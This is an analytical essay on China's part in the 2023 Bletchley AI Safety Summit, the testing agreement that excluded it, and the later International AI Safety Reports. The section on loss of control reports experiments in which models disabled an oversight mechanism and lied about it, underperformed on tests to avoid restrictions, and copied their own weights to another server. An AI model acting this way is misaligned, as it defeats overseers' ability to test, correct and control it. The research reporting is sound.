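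The countries promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network. A government's attempt to keep all Chinese scientists out of all international research on frontier safety would be hard to reconcile with that promise. But under the Declaration, the network "encompasses and complements" existing and new cooperation of every size, including plurilateral cooperation, which involves a limited number of states. The institutes' Network of 2024 therefore did not breach the Declaration merely by starting without China, although China could reasonably say that "internationally inclusive" had not led it to expect a closed group.

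### Wu Zhaohui's speech and China's own proposal

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, sharing the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Reporters quoted him from an official translation. According to Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters, Wu said that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", and called for cooperation to make AI technologies public "on open source terms". *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, also reports that Wu wanted "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and said that AI must always remain under human control.

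All four points come almost word for word from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi had announced it two weeks earlier at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting about China's programme of investment abroad. China's ambassador to the United Nations then sent the text to the Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). China therefore arrived at Bletchley with a finished position that it had already presented to the United Nations, where almost every state is represented. Its delegation promoted the Initiative at the summit, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

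The claim to equal rights was partly about American export controls on chips. In the Initiative, it appears in the same paragraph as China's opposition to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries from developing AI and to supply-chain barriers. The Reuters report of the speech includes the claim but not the complaints. Xinhua reported neither, only a general appeal to "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit". If these accounts are representative, Wu left out the complaints, which suited a meeting where China wanted to be welcome.

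Open release means publishing a model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. This helps a country that is behind, because its companies can build on foreign work. The danger is that nobody can recall a published model. A roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made this point the same day. Its summary in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) acknowledges that open models help research, but expresses "particular concern" about misuse. Yi Zeng attended as a scientist and was summarising other people's discussion, so the summary is not evidence of a split in the Chinese government. Wu was not alone on the subject, as France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also warned against discarding open source "upfront", according to Science and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety*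 (2023). The Declaration does not mention open release.

Wu was much closer to his hosts on testing and human control. A system based on risk levels would apply stricter checks to more dangerous models, and the Declaration also allows countries to classify risks. But agreeing on the principle does not settle who decides what is risky. China's 2023 rules required a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion, a risk that was not the British organisers' main concern.

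The biggest differences between the Initiative and the Declaration are the Declaration's omissions. China did not get its claim to equal rights, its criticism of exclusive groups or its rule of respect for national sovereignty into the Declaration. It also failed to get a reference to a new UN institution for governing AI, which the Initiative supports discussing. The Declaration refers only to existing international forums and future summits. It also omits the Initiative's call for caution in military AI and its principle of deciding by consensus.

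The Initiative contains nothing about frontier models, catastrophic harm, biotechnology or alignment. It refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", misuse by terrorists and criminals, and keeping AI under human control. At Bletchley, China agreed to a more specific and more alarming description of the danger than the one it had published twelve days before. This was the clearest gain from including China, because other governments could now quote words it had agreed to when discussing loss of control or biological misuse with Beijing. The agreement did not require China to do anything about the dangers it had acknowledged.

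### Did China's presence weaken the text?

If China's presence weakened the Declaration, a comparable text agreed without China should be stronger. The closest is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), which the G7 released on 30 October. It has eleven points and is much more detailed than the Declaration. Under the code, developers should have their own staff and independent outsiders test a model before release and at several other stages. The methods include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Developers should also publish a report on every significant new release, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and watch for disloyal employees.

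| | The Declaration, with China | The G7 code, without China | China's Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly addressed to | Governments | Developers | Governments |
| Dangers named | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, cyber and biological risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, self-copying models | Misuse by terrorists and criminals |
| Testing | Developers' responsibility, no details | Internal and independent tests at several stages | A system based on risk levels |
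| Release of models | No mention | Secure storage of weights, limited access | Open-source terms |
| Checking of promises | None | Governments will propose monitoring tools | None |
| Democracy | No mention | Developers should not undermine democratic values | One of humanity's "common values" |

The table shows that the code, written without China, has far more substance than the Declaration. This seems to support the critics, but the two documents had different purposes. The code instructs companies, and governments can be very specific about what they want others to do. In the Declaration, governments describe a danger and state their wish to cooperate. The code is also "voluntary guidance" that repeatedly uses the qualifier "as appropriate" and lets jurisdictions apply it in their own way. On the day of its release, the G7 had not published a list of companies that accepted it, according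 to Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023).

It is fairer to compare what governments promised to do themselves, and there the gap is much smaller. The G7 governments committed to developing proposals for tools that would help hold companies to the code. That goes further than the Declaration, but it is only a promise to make proposals, and seven close allies took five months to agree on it.

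The Declaration describes the danger more strongly than the G7 text in some ways. It uses the word "catastrophic" and refers to alignment with human intent, which the G7 text does not, although the G7 text lists more weapons and mentions models that copy themselves and events that could set off a chain reaction harming an entire city. Sunak had wanted a first international statement to name the most extreme risks, and China's presence evidently did not stop the other countries from doing so.

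Britain's own record of the meeting is another test, because the British government wrote it alone and did not need China's consent. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes several bolder ideas that participants discussed. Several participants wanted to give voluntary commitments legal force in due course. Others suggested treating some models as dangerous until their developers had proved them safe, or giving governments a role in testing during training. Participants left these ideas for later summits. The summary does not identify who opposed them, so China may have. But the G7, which wrote its code without China, had not included any of them either.

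The size and variety of the group also weaken the critics' case. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria were also on the list, and any of them might have resisted stricter duties or a reference to democracy. The United States, home to most frontier developers, had relied mainly on voluntary commitments from its companies. Clifford recalls that the organisers expected a thin global text, which suggests that they had aimed low in advance, possibly because of China, but only the drafting history could show whether China removed anything.

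The most plausible effect of China's participation is that the Declaration omits democracy, but even there the evidence is weak. China had included "democracy" among humanity's common values in its own Initiative, presumably with a different meaning, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had their own reasons to avoid the word. The Declaration does refer to human rights and fundamental freedoms. The comparison suggests that a declaration by 27 countries and the European Union without China would have been only slightly deeper. It doesn't show whether a much smaller group could have agreed on more, and any such difference could be due to the group's size as much as to China's absence.

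### The timing of the G7 code

The code came out just before the summit, which satisfied Japan's reported condition for bringing China into the talks. It is less clear whether anyone planned this.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the G7 hurried. Its leaders had asked for the work by the end of 2023, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reports that Japan had planned to give them a final report in November or December, so 30 October was early. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) believed that the summit had spurred other jurisdictions to act faster, and mentioned the G7 in that context.

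None of these sources connects the date with China. Table.Media reported only that the G7 settled the code while Germany's digital minister was in the United States to coordinate AI policy. A simpler explanation is that every G7 government was going to the summit, and governments like to have something to announce at such meetings. The White House issued its executive order on AI on the same day as the code. Speaking to the summit by video, the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, referred to the G7's statement and promised a fuller policy framework by the end of the year, according to The Japan Times. The code was therefore an early instalment, and the main timetable had not changed. The summit probably influenced the date, but the idea that the G7 chose it to make China's attendance acceptable to Japan remains a guess.

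### First assessments

British ministers were pleased that China had come at all. Donelan called its attendance a "massive" gesture and compared AI with climate change, where countries cannot achieve enough by acting separately, NBC DFW reported. The American government distanced itself from the invitation. Jane Hartley, the American ambassador in London, told Reuters on the eve of the summit, "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US," in remarks carried by NDTV. This is firmer evidence of American reservations than the August reports, although she did not say that Britain was wrong to invite China. Raimondo still shared the stage with Wu, so those reservations did not prevent American officials from taking part.

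Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre, a Dutch research institute, considered the agreement "very significant" because the two largest technology powers had put their differences aside. He thought AI regulation was "low-hanging fruit" for a meeting that Xi and President Biden were expected to hold later that month. Sim added in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* that this was the first international agreement both countries had signed since an Arctic fishing agreement in 2018. That could only be true of multilateral agreements, since the two signed a bilateral trade deal in January 2020. The claim also groups a statement that imposes no obligations with a binding fisheries agreement.

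Three specialists Henshall interviewed that week were more careful. Jeffrey Ding thought it "so important" that Britain had invited China, which he counted as one of the two major players. Chinese companies still lagged behind, but they were investing heavily, and he said this could change soon. His argument is about who needed to attend, so it would hold even if the resulting text were worthless.

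Bill Drexel thought that anyone who saw the summit as the United States and China coming together on AI would "miss the forest for the trees". He described American policy as "something close to economic war" because of the chip controls, and he heard the same conflict in Wu's speech. Wu had defended open release, which benefits China and which some in the West were beginning to question, and had alluded to the controls when he spoke of every nation's right to AI.

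Drexel was less sure what to make of China's interest in safety. On 26 October several Chinese academics, including the well-known computer scientist Andrew Yao, had called for tighter regulation of advanced AI in a paper with foreign colleagues. Chinese authorities do not usually welcome public demands, so Drexel suspected that the academics had cleared the paper with officials first. If so, the government might be worried about the risks, or it might see other benefits in joining the discussion, such as gaining time for its own developers. China's agreement to the Declaration does not show which motive it had, because it could agree for either reason without giving anything up.

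He did see one way the United States and China could cooperate without trusting each other. If Chinese leaders decided that the chip controls had made it impossible to keep up, they might press for strict international safety rules to slow American companies down. This fits Clifford's impression that Beijing was easier to deal with while it felt far behind. It also implies that China's interest in strict rules could fade as its models improved.

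Robert Trager was the most hopeful of the three about what might follow. He thought future summits could complement the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing, and that it was good "to have multiple irons in the fire". He also thought rivals could still cooperate on shared interests, as his example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggested. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and international inspectors check their nuclear material. The countries at Bletchley had agreed that a danger existed, but had not yet decided what any of them should give up to reduce it, or who would check that they did.

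## The second day and the testing agreement without China

### A summit in two parts

On the summit's second day, some of the countries at Bletchley held a smaller meeting and agreed that governments should help to test new AI models. Britain did not list China among those present.

The idea of admitting China to only part of the summit had become public in mid-September. *Sunak may ban China from half of AI summit amid spying concerns* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023) reported in the Guardian that Downing Street had already invited China, but that Sunak was considering barring its officials from half the event. Sources told the newspaper that China might attend only on the first day. The article linked this to concern about Chinese spying, which was in the news after the recent arrest of a parliamentary researcher. Spying was probably not the only reason, since a restricted invitation might also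 satisfy Japan and the other allies with reservations.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official programme of 16 October, described the sessions for each day but not which countries would attend them. The first day had an opening session for everyone, followed by eight roundtables, four on the risks of frontier AI and four on what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do about them. On the second day Sunak would gather a "small group of governments, companies and experts" while Donelan met her "international counterparts" again to agree on next steps. A minister could therefore be at Bletchley on 2 November without belonging to Sunak's group.

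Sunak planned two sessions, and China was not on the list for either. According to The National (2023), the first was about international priorities for the next five years, with the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations expected in person and Japan, South Korea and Singapore by video. The heads of the main AI companies would join the second, which would cover a plan for state-backed testing of models before their release.

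Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, came closest to explaining this in public. On the first day he told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join", according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). In June the government had used "like-minded" to describe the summit's whole guest list, but by November the term applied only to part of the second day.

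### Where Wu Zhaohui was on 2 November

The public events of the second day gave the impression that the Chinese delegation had left. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who had spoken at the opening, did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why Britain had excluded China from the final day, he did not answer directly, but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process. Quartz reported that China did not attend the second day.

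China's science ministry contradicted this on 3 November, telling Reuters that Wu had attended what the news agency called a top-level ministerial meeting the day before. Asked why he had not featured in the public events, the ministry referred reporters to the British department responsible. A British spokesperson would not comment on the participation of individual countries.

Two other accounts support the ministry's claim that Chinese officials attended both days. Pandaily's *Chinese Representatives Attend the AI Safety Summit* reports that Wu did so and held talks with other countries, though it gives no times or places. Horsfall's *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, also has Chinese officials there on both days, but adds that Britain did not invite them to a public meeting on the safety and security risks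 of AI.

These accounts conflict less if Wu was at one of the meetings that ran alongside Sunak's. The UK Government published notes on three roundtables held that day, led by Dowden, Donelan and Cleverly. One that Donelan led dealt with cooperation after the summit, and its notes mention remarks by "some ministers". Wu, as a vice-minister of science, would have fitted in well there. If he attended, he could accurately say he had been at a ministerial meeting, even though Britain's list for the prime minister's meeting correctly omitted him.

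The scientific report on AI that Britain commissioned at the summit offers some indirect evidence that China was present on the second day. The UK Government's summary of the summit dates the agreement to support the report to 2 November, and says that all the countries in attendance welcomed it and that "digital ministers" committed to work on it together. If those countries included China, its representative may well have been in the room, although officials could also have settled the agreement beforehand.

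But the notes on the roundtables do not list attendees, so this remains a guess. Reuters understood the ministry differently. Its report treats the ministerial meeting and Sunak's meeting as the same event, and its headline puts China in the leaders' meeting. If Reuters is right, Britain left Wu out of the official record of a session he attended.

Reuters mentioned several possible reasons for Britain's silence. One was protocol, because Wu was junior to the other participants. That could explain the photograph, but hardly the refusal to confirm his attendance afterwards. Another was that Britain wanted to present a united front and China did not back the testing agreement. Domestic politics may also have mattered, since Conservative critics had objected to China's presence even on the first day. None of this explains why the government could not say after the summit which meeting Wu had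 attended. If it was only a roundtable on next steps, saying so would have been harmless.

### What the testing agreement says

The G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union joined the testing agreement. *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement the UK government issued as chair, also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All were American or American-owned except Mistral, which is French.

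Eighteen of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Declaration were therefore missing, including India and Brazil as well as China. The group was not much bigger than the G7.

The participants acknowledged the need to rigorously assess the risks of new frontier models before and after release, including by looking for harmful capabilities. Testing before release can reveal a danger in time for the developer to fix it. Later tests can find problems that appear only when many people use the model.

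Developers remain responsible for designing and running safety tests and for fixing the problems they find. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in making sure that outsiders also evaluate models developed in their countries. These outside tests should focus on dangers to national security and public safety and on serious harm to society. Governments may work on the tests with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They plan to share the results with countries where the model will be used, if they can do so safely and securely.

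If an American company were preparing to release a new model in several countries, the American government would make sure that someone outside the company tested it. Britain's new AI Safety Institute might help, and the American government might share the results with France if the company planned to offer the model there. France would still have the right to protect its citizens from the model, but it would not be entitled to see the results, because the American government could decide that sharing them was unsafe.

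The governments also planned to develop common testing methods, exchange staff, do research together and, "in due course", write shared standards. They would each invest in their own ability to test models, "depending on their circumstances". Britain set the only milestone, which was to have its own institute ready to assess the next generation of models, some of which companies would release in 2024.

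The statement's wording makes it fairly clear that the agreement was voluntary, although UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported on the day that it was unclear whether it was voluntary or binding. The verbs the statement uses for governments include "recognise", "plan" and "will plan to". It does not say what should happen if a government does not carry out its plans, a company refuses a test or a model fails one, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release.

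Ministers and officials described the agreement in stronger terms than the statement on testing used. In his closing speech, Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing models before their release. The UK Government's summary reports that the companies promised to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. The statement on testing doesn't include that promise, and in it the companies, like the governments, only recognise the importance of working together. The word "appropriate" also leaves open who would choose the tests and how much access the testers would get.

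The participants' comments suggest different levels of enthusiasm. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Singapore announced a direct partnership with the British institute to build tools for evaluating frontier models. Raimondo said the British and American institutes would work "in lockstep". Germany said only that it noted the British institute with interest and looked forward to exploring cooperation. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, welcomed the work but warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

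Even so, the agreement went further than the Declaration. On the first day, China and the other countries had agreed that developers were responsible for safety and that governments should build technical expertise. On the second day, the smaller group agreed that governments should make sure someone other than the developer tests frontier models, and planned to share the results. In its code, the G7 had asked companies to arrange independent tests, whereas the testing agreement gave governments a role in them.

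It is harder to say how much of this the agreement caused. Sunak had announced the British institute a week earlier, and Raimondo had announced an American one on the first day of the summit. Sunak said the two institutes made the agreement possible. He also welcomed the companies' willingness to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had to their models. Britain and the United States would probably have tested some models anyway, so the agreement added little to their testing. It may have mattered more to countries such as Singapore or Italy, which gained a weak claim to share in the work.

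### Whether Britain asked China to join

Reuters reported that China did not back the agreement and that its science ministry declined to say why. Britain may have offered China the text and been turned down, or nobody may have asked China to back it. Neither government has said publicly which happened.

The circumstances suggest that Britain did not seriously ask China to join the testing agreement. Newspapers reported the plan to keep China out of part of the summit almost seven weeks before the agreement, so the plan cannot have been a response to a Chinese refusal at Bletchley. On the first day, Dowden also presented China's absence from some sessions as Britain's choice.

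The text supports the same conclusion, since it describes cooperation among governments with "aligned interests". According to the UK Government's summary, the participants agreed on the plan in recognition of their "existing close partnership", which Britain did not think it had with Beijing. The agreement was also built around companies and their home governments, so inviting China would have made little sense without at least one Chinese developer, and no Chinese company was on the list.

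British officials had spent weeks talking to Beijing, and they may still have raised testing privately and met with little interest. China had reasons to be cautious, since joining might have obliged it to discuss the weaknesses of Chinese models with governments that were restricting its supply of chips. But Wu had called for a risk-based testing system the day before, so China was not opposed to testing in principle.

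If China refused to join the testing agreement, its absence is evidence that it would accept general statements about risk but resist anything more practical. But Britain may never have asked, in which case the absence does not show how far China would have gone. The evidence does not support treating the missing Chinese name as proof that Beijing was not serious, as some critics of the invitation might.

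### One summit with two levels of agreement

The two-day format was a practical way to handle the trade-off between breadth and depth. A large and varied group agreed on a text describing the danger, and a smaller group set out plans to test for it in a separate text. China could not weaken the second text, and it still signed the first despite being excluded from the second.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have started with the smaller group and admitted others later, but Britain started with the larger and smaller groups at the same time and gave them different tasks. In Gilligan's treaty, a reluctant state has its own, looser limit, whereas China had no limit at all under the testing agreement.

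Test results are sensitive, which was a good reason to separate testing from the rest of the summit. The allies trusted each other much more than they trusted China, and a frank meeting is difficult when one participant must not hear the results.

The testing agreement, however, shows that leaving China out was far from enough to produce deep commitments. Even with only allies and friendly companies present, the participants agreed to little more than plans, so China was not what held them back. Some governments may have been unwilling to bind their companies, and others had no institute able to do the testing. The exclusion probably helped more with the later exchange of information than with the wording of the statement.

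The arrangement also left a gap in what the group could test, because it covered no Chinese developers. Chinese companies had launched at least 130 large language models, about 40 per cent of the world's total, against 50 per cent for American companies, according to figures from the brokerage CLSA that the Global Times took from Reuters. These figures overstate the immediate gap, because they count a small chatbot the same as a frontier model. In 2023 the ten companies on the list included most of the developers that worried the organisers. The gap would grow if Chinese developers caught up, a possibility that ministers had used to justify inviting China.

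### A place in the outer room

Chinese commentators had objected to partial participation well before the summit. The day after the Guardian's story, Cui Hongjian, now at Beijing Foreign Studies University, called the proposed one-day limit a "discriminative restriction" and said China could respond by staying away (Global Times, *UK continued hyping of 'China spies' farce exposed Sunak admin's weakness*, 2023). Li Guanjie, of the Shanghai Academy of Global Governance and Area Studies, added that some Chinese companies might not come because they would fear for their safety amid the talk of spies.

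China Daily's editorial of 18 September objected to China's exclusion from rule-making as well as to the insult. It said that, given China's leading role in AI, it was "ludicrous" for a Chinese delegation to attend and "await decisions made by 'like-minded' countries". The newspaper blamed Washington for the restriction, suspected that a "US-led club" meant to impose its own rules, and wanted Britain to treat China as a full participant. On the eve of the summit, Qin An, a security specialist quoted by the Global Times, similarly complained about countries that followed the United States in forming a "small circle" of core allies.

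These are state-run newspapers, and their commentators had an interest in portraying a limited invitation as a slight. But the testing agreement gave the complaint some substance. The smaller group planned to develop common testing methods and, eventually, shared standards. If those standards spread, a Chinese company that wanted to sell its models abroad might have to meet rules China had not helped write. The previous day's Declaration would not have given Beijing any say in them.

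British ministers never answered this complaint in detail. Dowden replied, in effect, that a country can attend a summit without attending every session, and that some work is suitable only for like-minded countries. Sunak pointed to the Declaration as proof that engagement had worked. After the summit, he told Elon Musk that a serious conversation required inviting China, Henshall reported. The UK Government's summary recorded that many participants wanted to "look beyond traditional groupings" and work with countries that held different views. It mentioned China's Global AI Governance Initiative among useful efforts elsewhere.

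Robert Trager made a better case for Britain's approach than its ministers did. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), he credited Britain with creating a continuing forum for broad engagement "rather than replicating a G7-like forum". This fairly describes the first day, but the second looked much like a G7 meeting with a few extra guests. Japan, however, had reportedly preferred to leave China out of the top-level talks for the time being. Compared with that alternative, China gained a seat at the opening, a part in drafting the Declaration and a claim to attend the next summit.

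The testing agreement also imposed nothing on China. Each government would see to the testing of models developed in its own country, so Chinese companies remained subject to Chinese rules. The participants promised to "look to expand their cooperation with further countries", particularly developing ones, so China could in principle join later. But any new member would presumably need the "aligned interests" described in the statement, and Britain had just declined to call China like-minded.

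China attended despite the threat to stay away, which Cui had made as an academic and not on the government's behalf. It sent a vice-minister, agreed to the Declaration and was friendly afterwards. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported after the summit that Wu was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides", and that his delegation had asked for developing countries to have a larger role in governing AI. Beijing evidently thought partial participation was better than none. Its ministry still made a point of telling Reuters that Wu had been there on the second day, which suggests that it disliked appearing to have been shut out.

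Shen Yi, who directs research on cyberspace at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times before the summit that China could hold its own, more influential global meeting on AI instead of waiting for others to decide.

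## The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley and China's part in it

### The mandate of 2 November 2023

On the day that some governments and companies reached the testing agreement without China, Britain announced that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support a report on the state of scientific knowledge about frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists China among those countries. The scientific report would summarise existing research on what the models can do and what risks they pose, without recommending policies. Britain provided the secretariat and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing.

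Sunak said that every country had committed to nominate experts to advise on the report. As he had a week earlier, he named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his inspiration, because governments had set it up to reach an international scientific consensus.

The comparison is only partly accurate. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but the IPCC's members are governments, and their delegates go through each summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on the wording. The process is slow and lets a reluctant government soften a sentence, but afterwards no member can easily dismiss the summary as somebody else's opinion, and negotiators in the UN climate talks can treat it as common ground.

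The UK government said IPCC practice had inspired the principles for the AI report. Like the IPCC, Bengio's team summarises published research and stays neutral on policy. But the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) do not require governments to approve the report. The Chair has the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". The report also has less formal authority than the IPCC's reports, because no treaty or negotiation depends on it and no international organisation owns it. The UK government (2025) said Britain had agreed to keep running the secretariat until the participating countries find it a permanent home.

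This design largely avoids the trade-off between breadth and depth, because Bengio can publish a sentence that the Chinese or US government dislikes. China's nominee can give him comments to consider but has no veto. The drawback is that no government has agreed to what he publishes.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests an intermediate design, in which an advisory council would approve the reports of a planned UN panel on AI to encourage "political buy-in". The council would aim for consensus but could amend or approve a text by a two-thirds majority. A single government could not block a finding, though a large enough minority could.

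### How the writers handle disagreement

Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The second edition had more than 30 writers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel of national nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider all the comments and use those they think appropriate.

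The 2024 rules require the panel to meet at least twice for each report. If the nominees disagree, Bengio and the secretariat try to reach consensus, and if they fail, he decides. The nominees then see a nearly final version and can ask for any remaining objection to appear in a footnote or appendix.

The appendix to the interim edition of May 2024 prints objections from only one nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also thought the lack of attention to human rights assessments was a significant omission. The appendix has no objections from China's nominee, who had the same opportunity to object. The later editions' tables of contents list no such appendix.

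### The Chinese contributors

China's nominee for the interim edition was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists him on its panel, as does the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The second edition, published in February 2026, lists China among the nominating countries but does not name the nominees. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025 while the second edition was in preparation, still includes Yi Zeng. He was therefore probably China's nominee for all three editions, although he could have been replaced after that update.

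| | Interim edition, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts contributing | 75 | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries with a nominee | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| China's nominee | Yi Zeng | Yi Zeng | Not named (Yi Zeng in July 2025) |
| Senior advisers from mainland China | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |
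| Writer from mainland China | Kwan Yee Ng | Kwan Yee Ng | Kwan Yee Ng |
| Major Chinese AI company among reviewers | No companies consulted | Zhipu.ai | None |
| American nominee | Saif M. Khan | Saif M. Khan | None |

Yao and Zhang are both at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao was one of the academics who had called for tighter regulation just before the summit. Kwan Yee Ng works for Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The first two editions also had Leila Khalatbari as a writer and Pascale Fung as a senior adviser, both from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

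Under the rules, Beijing chose only its nominee, and Bengio chose the others. Their participation shows that prominent Chinese researchers were willing to put their names to an international report on the dangers of AI, but is little evidence of their government's position. Their influence on the text was probably modest, since most of the writers worked in North America or Europe.

A more practical weakness is that no major Chinese developer reviewed the second edition, so the companies that knew most about Chinese models had no recorded part in checking its claims about those models. Zhipu.ai, a developer of language models, had reviewed the first full edition alongside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Those three American-owned companies also reviewed the second edition, together with OpenAI and others.

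Yi Zeng also works on frontier risk in Chinese-led bodies. The World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, reported in March that he had chaired a meeting of more than 50 experts about a separate report on understanding and governing the risks of frontier AI. He was by then dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. His involvement in both projects makes it easier for findings to pass between them, though it does not show that either has changed the other.

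### The missing American nominee

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. The Department of Commerce had supplied its nominee for the first two editions, and the July 2025 list names Abby Warren, one of the department's lawyers. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update between editions, still gave the number of countries on the panel as 30. Three months later there were 29, and comparing the lists shows that only the United States had left.

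Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general, having just left the World Health Organization.

The withdrawal probably did little damage to the science, because American academics remained among the writers and advisers and American companies still reviewed the draft. It was more awkward politically. Critics of the invitation had expected in 2023 that China would be the unreliable participant, but in 2026 the United States, home to most of the leading developers, was missing from the list while China remained on it. China's continued participation is weak evidence of commitment, however, because the panel requires so little of governments that China had to do almost nothing to stay and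 the United States could leave with almost no consequences.

### Loss of control in the successive editions

The Declaration left open how likely catastrophic harm from AI was, and the scientists advising the governments do not agree on the answer either.

The interim edition called the likelihood of extreme failures of control "highly contentious". The experts disagreed about whether developers would build sufficiently capable AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with little human oversight, in the medium term, and whether technical safeguards and regulation would be ready in time. The edition noted that the public statement on extinction risk, which several hundred researchers had signed, did not explicitly mention loss of control. It added that expert opinion could not replace research, of which there was little.

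According to the report, losing control of an AI system would not necessarily be catastrophic, just as computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Scenarios in which an advanced agent harms people who obstruct its goals remained hypothetical, because the systems of 2024 lacked the necessary abilities.

The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were much stronger than any earlier system's in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that these results were relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, but that there was no evidence yet of the model's effects in the real world and not enough information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

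The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had more experiments to discuss. It defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as access to important computer networks.

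Most of the new evidence concerned what models could do. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. This is a problem for governments that rely on testing, because a model that can recognise a test may appear less dangerous than it is.

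In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps needed to spread by themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting computing power. The report concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. It also noted that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its conclusion about what current systems cannot do may therefore go out of date quickly.

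Experts still disagreed about the likelihood. Some considered even human extinction plausible, while others thought that AI would never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributed this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. Two years of research had produced better evidence about existing models, but experts still disagreed about how well that evidence could predict the behaviour of more capable ones.

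None of these discussions sorts opinions by country, so they do not show which side the Chinese contributors took. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major Chinese think tank with ties to the state acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Governments can accept the findings of February 2026 and still disagree about whether to take this position or prepare at once, since the writers also thought that managing the risk could require substantial preparation in advance.

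### What the nominees' participation shows

The British government sometimes implied that the countries endorsed the findings, as when its announcement of the interim edition described the research as "supported by over 30 nations". The countries had supported the report's development, but each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent their governments' views, and the 2026 edition adds that the panel gave "technical feedback only".

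The nominees also had different relationships with their governments. In the first full edition, the British nominee was a department's chief scientific adviser and the American worked for the Department of Commerce. Japan chose an executive at Sony, and India chose a university professor. An official's comments are more likely than a professor's to reflect a ministry's view. Yi Zeng is a scientist at a state academy, so he was hardly independent of the Chinese state, but Beijing could disown his opinions more easily than those of a serving official.

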